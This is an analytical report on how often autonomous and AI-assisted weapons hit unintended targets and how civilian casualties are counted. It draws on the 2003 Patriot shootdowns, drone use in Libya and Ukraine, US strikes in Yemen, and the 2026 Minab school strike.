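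They suggest several ways AI could correct an estimate shortly before an attack. Software could warn of people approaching the target, or compare a new image with the one used for the estimate and flag changes, such as an extra car beside a building. It could also detect that a drone has started following the wrong vehicle, or recognise a red cross on a roof, which the Australian military has tested in the field. An autonomous munition could use similar checks to call off its own attack, but they would help less if they relied on the same camera and software that made the original mistake. For example, a program that has misidentified a bus as a troop carrier may also fail to detect the passengers.

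### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 covers both civilian harm and AI. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and reported that it adds material on "civilian harm mitigation" and a chapter on the future of targeting. A Joint Staff spokesperson called both additions key updates. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders can't check whether the new one changes how analysts estimate casualties.

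Only the doctrine's chapter on the future anticipates AI starting actions while a human monitors. The doctrine expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it. It acknowledges that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. It warns against depending too much on AI's output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever automated tools they use.

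Faster attacks would leave less time for estimates. The 2015 instruction already allows a quick estimate when a target may soon disappear. An observer on the ground or an aircrew makes it, usually by word of mouth and without the detailed analysis of nearby buildings. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode" that can increase the risk. If AI started many attacks within minutes, people would have to rely on these quick estimates more often or let software make the full estimate. Software could do the arithmetic instantly, but the result would still depend on current information about who was in the area and on how often the system misidentified its targets.

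AI might also improve that information. The doctrine predicts that AI will compare data from several sensors to check whether a report is true. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a person to examine. This comparison could catch a school missing from the no-strike list, but it would not detect a family on a tractor.

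## Counting unintended engagements and civilian harm after use

If a munition misidentifies a family's tractor as a tank and attacks it, the commander may never find out. The munition destroys itself in the attack, and its last transmission may record only a dive at a tank. An army that counts only the errors it learns about can therefore report a low error rate even for a bad weapon. For example, if 20 of 1,000 attacks hit the wrong thing but investigators learn of only five, the reported error rate is 0.5% instead of the true 2%.

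### What an investigator needs

Classifying an attack takes five kinds of evidence. The table shows what evidence a British inquiry had about a Tornado jet that an American Patriot missile shot down in 2003.

| Evidence | What the British inquiry knew | What nobody can conclude without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The order and its limits | The crew could fire in self-defence at missiles attacking their radar | Whether the weapon hit something the commander wanted to attack |
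| The system's mode | The software classified the target and the crew launched the missile | Whether software or a person chose the target |
| Sensor and decision logs | The radar showed a missile symbol, and the aircraft did not answer an electronic challenge | Why the error happened, and whether other copies will repeat it |
| The identity of the object | It was a British aircraft, whose wreckage and data recorder survived | Whether there was an error at all |
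| The harm | Two airmen died | How serious the error was, and whether collateral damage exceeded the commander's limit |

Physical evidence and records of an attack can't replace each other. A burnt-out school bus shows what a drone hit and whom it harmed, but without the order, an investigator can't rule out a deliberate crime. If nobody recorded whether the software or a pilot was in control, the investigator also can't tell whether to count the attack as the autonomous weapon's error or the pilot's. A complete log may show that the software gave the bus a 94% chance of being a troop carrier, which explains the attack but isn't evidence of what the vehicle was.

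The evidence is also usually split between the attacking force, which knows the order and the weapon's operating mode and has the logs, and the people at the site, who know what the weapon hit and who died. Loitering munitions make this worse because their onboard records may be destroyed with them. A munition could send its records by radio before it dives, but not through heavy jamming, which gives a force the most reason to let it attack without a pilot.

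### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot's software classifies the objects its radar tracks, and the system can then fire automatically or leave the launch to its crew. The British and American governments published findings on the two friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down during the invasion of Iraq.

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). As it began to descend, a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, which friendly aircraft automatically answer with a code, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

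The British board of inquiry found eight contributory factors:

- The Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria covered the many types available worldwide, not just the known Iraqi threat, and were broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land.
- The rules of engagement did not stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified.
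- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It had not focused on false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
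- Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.
- The planners of the return route had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.
- The instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF were misleading.

The board thought a reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the attack despite the other seven factors. It said only that the missing codes made the accident more likely. If the power failure had disabled the whole IFF set, the Tornado would not have answered the unencrypted challenge either.

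The crew had complied with their rules of engagement, but the engagement was still unintended if judged by the order, which covered missiles, not the friendly aircraft they hit. An investigator who asked only whether the crew hit the object they selected would have to call it intended.

One of the board's eight headings is "Autonomous Patriot battery operation", where "autonomous" means that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters, not that the system chose its targets alone. A researcher who counted autonomous attacks by searching official documents for the word "autonomous" would misclassify this case.

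On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (Arms Control Wonk, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). The Defense Science Board's account (2005) suggests that this time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The board's full report is classified, and its public summary doesn't state which mode the battery was in. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), officers ordered the launchers to be made ready while they assessed the supposed missile, but the battery was set to fire automatically and launched at once. If so, the battery engaged the F/A-18 autonomously, whereas people approved the engagement of the Tornado, although software misclassified both aircraft.

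The board criticised the Patriot's operating procedures as well as its poor identification system and the weak links between radars. The procedures were largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks, in which operators have to trust the software. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more control. It also acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, even though the military had its own records and could interview its own crews.

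The board counted three fratricide incidents, but in the third an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The Patriot therefore made only two unintended engagements. The board did not publish an error rate, but several can be calculated from its figures, and the choice of denominator matters as much here as it does for recognition software.

| Denominator | Patriot attacks on friendly aircraft | Rate |
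| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagements that the board describes | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Patriot fire units deployed | 2 among about 60 | One for every 30 units in a month |
| Coalition sorties | 2 in 41,000 | One in 20,500 |
| Chances for a Patriot unit to observe a friendly aircraft | 2 in "the millions" | About one in a million, or lower |

The 11 engagements are the nine Iraqi missiles and the two aircraft. The true total may be higher, because the appendix lists a briefing on "Patriot Volleys 2-15". However, a battery may fire more than one volley at a target. The sample is also very small. If the 11 engagements were independent, the upper 95% confidence bound would be 47%. The same calculation for sorties gives about one in 6,500.

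An officer deciding whether to let batteries fire automatically needs the rate per engagement to estimate the chance that the next launch will hit a friendly aircraft. The officer should also calculate this rate separately for each type of target. One of the ten objects that the batteries engaged as ballistic missiles was a friendly aircraft. The only object in the board's summary that a battery engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

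A pilot cares more about the rate per sortie, but one in 20,500 is an average over very different flights. The risk was presumably far higher for an aircraft with a broken IFF descending towards a battery, and the Tornado's crew didn't know that their IFF had failed.

### Thin evidence from Libya and Ukraine

The 2021 United Nations report on the Turkish Kargu-2 drone came from a panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya and covered attacks in 2020 on the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

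The panel did not establish that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone, though news reports soon presented this as perhaps the first such case. The "or" in the panel's wording makes it unclear which attacks the Kargu-2 made, and "remotely engaged" could describe a drone with a pilot. Even if a drone was programmed to attack autonomously, it may not have done so in a particular attack. The panel identified nobody whom a Kargu-2 had killed, and it published no orders or logs. Wreckage can confirm a drone's model, but usually not whether it was operating autonomously.

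Even proof that the drone attacked autonomously would not show that the attack was unintended, because the people who launched it may have wanted to hit exactly those convoys and fighters. The Libya incident therefore can't be counted as either an error or a correct attack.

In Ukraine, both sides use drones with automated terminal guidance. Typically a pilot flies the drone by video, marks a target on the screen, and lets software steer the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often worst. Because the pilot has selected the target, this is a semi-autonomous weapon under the American definition. It can still attack something else. If the marked lorry passes behind a tree, the software may start tracking a bus on the other side.

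That error would be hard to discover. Most public evidence of drone attacks in Ukraine is video from the drones themselves, and the picture often breaks up around when the software takes over. A second drone may film the impact, but the army that owns the recording has little reason to publish footage of its mistakes.

Available statistics do not show how often autonomous weapons strike unintended targets or harm civilians. Kateryna Bondar reported in a 2025 study for CSIS that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. A drone that failed may have crashed in a field, exploded beside the target or hit a passing car, and the success rate does not distinguish between these outcomes. The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine attributed more than a quarter of civilian deaths in January 2025 to short-range drones, but their figures do not separate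 attacks steered by software from those steered by a pilot.

There is some evidence of greater autonomy. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had, on a small scale, found and attacked targets without human control. This claim came from the manufacturer, without a list of attacks or victims. The strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is better documented, but nobody can count it as an error either without knowing the operators' orders.

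### Why casualty counts differ

Counts of civilian deaths are easier to find than counts of wrong attacks, but they often differ. In the spring of 2025, American forces bombed Houthi-held parts of Yemen for 52 days. The Department of War published its figures in its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm through public sources, made its own count, which Middle East Eye reported. A third count, by the Yemen Data Project, appears in Responsible Statecraft's *Pentagon says it killed at least 150 Yemeni civilians last year*. Mwatana for Human Rights, a Yemeni organisation, covered a longer period in *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026).

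| Who counted | What the count covers | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department of War | Three strikes in April 2025 | 153 | 243 |
| Airwars | The 2025 campaign | At least 224 | Not given here |
| Yemen Data Project | The 2025 campaign | At least 238 | 467 |
| Mwatana for Human Rights | 46 incidents, December 2023 to May 2025 | At least 213 | 363 |

The Pentagon and Mwatana both count 80 dead in the attack on the port of Ras Isa and 68 in the attack on a migrant detention centre in Saada, the two deadliest strikes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). (The Pentagon's text has the numbers of dead and injured at Saada reversed, but its table and total use 68.) Their counts differ for the smaller attacks, where the Pentagon counts five deaths, all from one strike, and Mwatana counts 65 from 44 incidents.

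The gap may narrow, because the Pentagon was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen in February 2026. Its total is 85 lower than the Yemen Data Project's, so the pending incidents would explain the whole difference if an average of five to six people died in each.

The standard of proof explains part of the gap. The Pentagon counts an incident only if it is "more likely than not" that its forces harmed civilians. Suppose there are ten reported incidents with five deaths each, and each report has a 40% chance of being true. The expected number of deaths is 20, but the official count would be zero. If each report had a 60% chance of being true, the expected number would be 30, but the official count would be 50.

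Airwars instead publishes doubtful reports and grades them. One record in its *Civilian Casualties* (2025) concerns three people reportedly injured in Sanaa on 2 May 2025. Several sources reported the injuries, but all quoted the health ministry, so Airwars treated them as a single source and graded the evidence "weak". Readers who notice the grades can choose whether to count such cases. Counting every record gives a higher total than counting only the well-supported ones.

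Counts also depend on what evidence investigators can get. The Pentagon's investigators didn't visit any of the three Yemeni sites or interview witnesses, because the area was contested. They relied on intelligence, imagery and public sources. Local researchers can talk to families and see graves, but they can't see the pilot's video or the strike log, and may have trouble proving whose aircraft dropped the bomb. Combining both kinds of evidence can change an old count. American forces had acknowledged killing a woman and a child in a strike near El Burr, Somalia, in April 2018. After civil society groups sent new information, investigators re-examined the footage with new methods, interviewed more people and concluded in 2025 that a teenage boy had also died.

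The groups may also disagree about who was a civilian. The Pentagon's count of civilian casualties excludes people who had lost their protection by taking part in hostilities, as well as its own staff and contractors. It also includes only direct deaths and injuries, not illness after a strike on a water main. The difference is starkest for American attacks on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, whose crews the administration accuses of smuggling drugs. The Pentagon counted no civilian casualties from these attacks in 2025. The Center for Civilians in Conflict, an American advocacy group, says the attacks killed more than 100 people that year by the government's own count, and regards them all as civilians. Better cameras or site visits would not settle this dispute, because both sides accept that the people died and disagree only about whether they were civilians.

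Analysts can sometimes use two overlapping lists of incidents to estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose a military confirms 30 incidents, a monitoring group confirms 40, and 20 are on both lists. The group has found two-thirds of the military's incidents. If it has also found two-thirds of all incidents, there were 60 in total, and 10 are on neither list. This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. In practice, big strikes tend to appear on both lists and small ones on neither, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

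### How the Minab investigation proceeded

The strike on the school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows the order in which investigators try to answer these questions. No published finding describes the strike as an attack by an autonomous weapon. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the most detailed account, drawing on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry.

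Investigators first had to establish whose missiles had hit the school. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that they were two American Tomahawks. The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March investigators had made a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, although President Trump had suggested that Iran might be to blame.

According to the officials, the missiles did not go astray, because planners had put the site itself on the target list as a Revolutionary Guard facility. A routine check after a strike would not have revealed that error and would have counted the attack on the school as a success. Such a check covers only whether the missile hit and destroyed the intended target, according to the Libertarian Institute's *CENTCOM ‘Locked Down’ Investigation Into Strikes on Iranian School* (2026), which relays a CNN report.

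Investigators then asked why the school was on the list. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows play markings on the ground. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Before the war, planners used Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, to cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. Some expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, denied responsibility for the underlying data and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

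The Jerusalem Post reported in March that officials thought it unlikely that AI had caused the mistake. This is compatible with the later criticism of Maven, because software can work as designed while its users skip a check they wrongly believe it has done. An inquiry into an autonomous weapon would have to look for the same kind of misunderstanding, such as a commander's mistaken belief that the munition could recognise a school.

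The death toll took longer to settle than the cause. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while a statement from Senator Jack Reed's office refers to at least 175. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the organization spent months searching public sources to list the victims by name and age. Others can check such a list for duplicates and omissions, which they cannot do with a total alone.

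Whether the strike was lawful is a separate matter with its own standard of proof. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States had committed a war crime, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, had told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). An active base next door would help explain the mistake, but it would not make the school building a military objective.

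In late September, the Pentagon still had not published its findings, though officials said the inquiry had been all but complete for months.

### American offices and reports in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has cut most of the staff who specialised in such investigations. In 2022 it adopted a plan to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm, with a central office and advisers in the regional commands. The programme had slightly under 200 people before the cuts and around two dozen, some part-time, by the start of the Iran war, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. Central Command, which ran the war, kept one of its 16 specialists. It had warned that cuts would increase the risk of "target misidentification", but the Army's civilian leadership called the programme redundant.

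No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such a review was usual but not required, and it is uncertain whether one would have caught the error. Funding cuts had a clearer effect on the counting of harm after strikes. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had made progress with the 2022 plan until early 2025 and then stopped funding parts of it, as Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. A database of civilian harm was among the parts that lost funding. On the day the inspector general's report came out, the commander of the Iran war said that the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026).

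Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the department has also developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Software could help by sorting thousands of posts and videos by place and time, but it can't interview witnesses, and someone still has to measure how often it dismisses true reports.

The cuts may be partly reversed. In April 2026, the Pentagon's policy chief proposed rebuilding the programme to 70 full-time staff, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not approved this by the end of August, according to NPR's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). The United States also skipped a meeting of the international group on civilian harm that it founded with the Netherlands in 2023. The Dutch had their own reasons to take part. According to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*,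 a 2015 operation in Iraq set off a munitions depot and killed at least 70 civilians, and the public learned of Dutch responsibility only in 2019.

The Pentagon is still legally required to report to Congress each year on civilian casualties from the previous year's operations. Amnesty International USA gives the deadline as 1 May. The report for 2025 arrived on 10 August (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The Pentagon had put the toll for 2024 at two dead and two injured (Al-Monitor, 2026), so the figure of 153 dead for 2025 was a very large increase. The report for 2026 will have to cover Iran, where American forces used more than 10,000 munitions.

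Nobody can use these reports to count unintended engagements by autonomous weapons. For each incident, the Pentagon's tables give the date, the place, a broad type of operation such as "air", and the numbers killed and injured. They don't identify the weapon, its mode or whether it hit the intended target. They would omit a drone strike that destroyed an empty ambulance, and also the two Patriot shootings, because all three people killed were military aircrew. The Senate's draft defence bill would require incident reports, which could help to measure errors only if they also stated how many attacks the weapons had made without incident.
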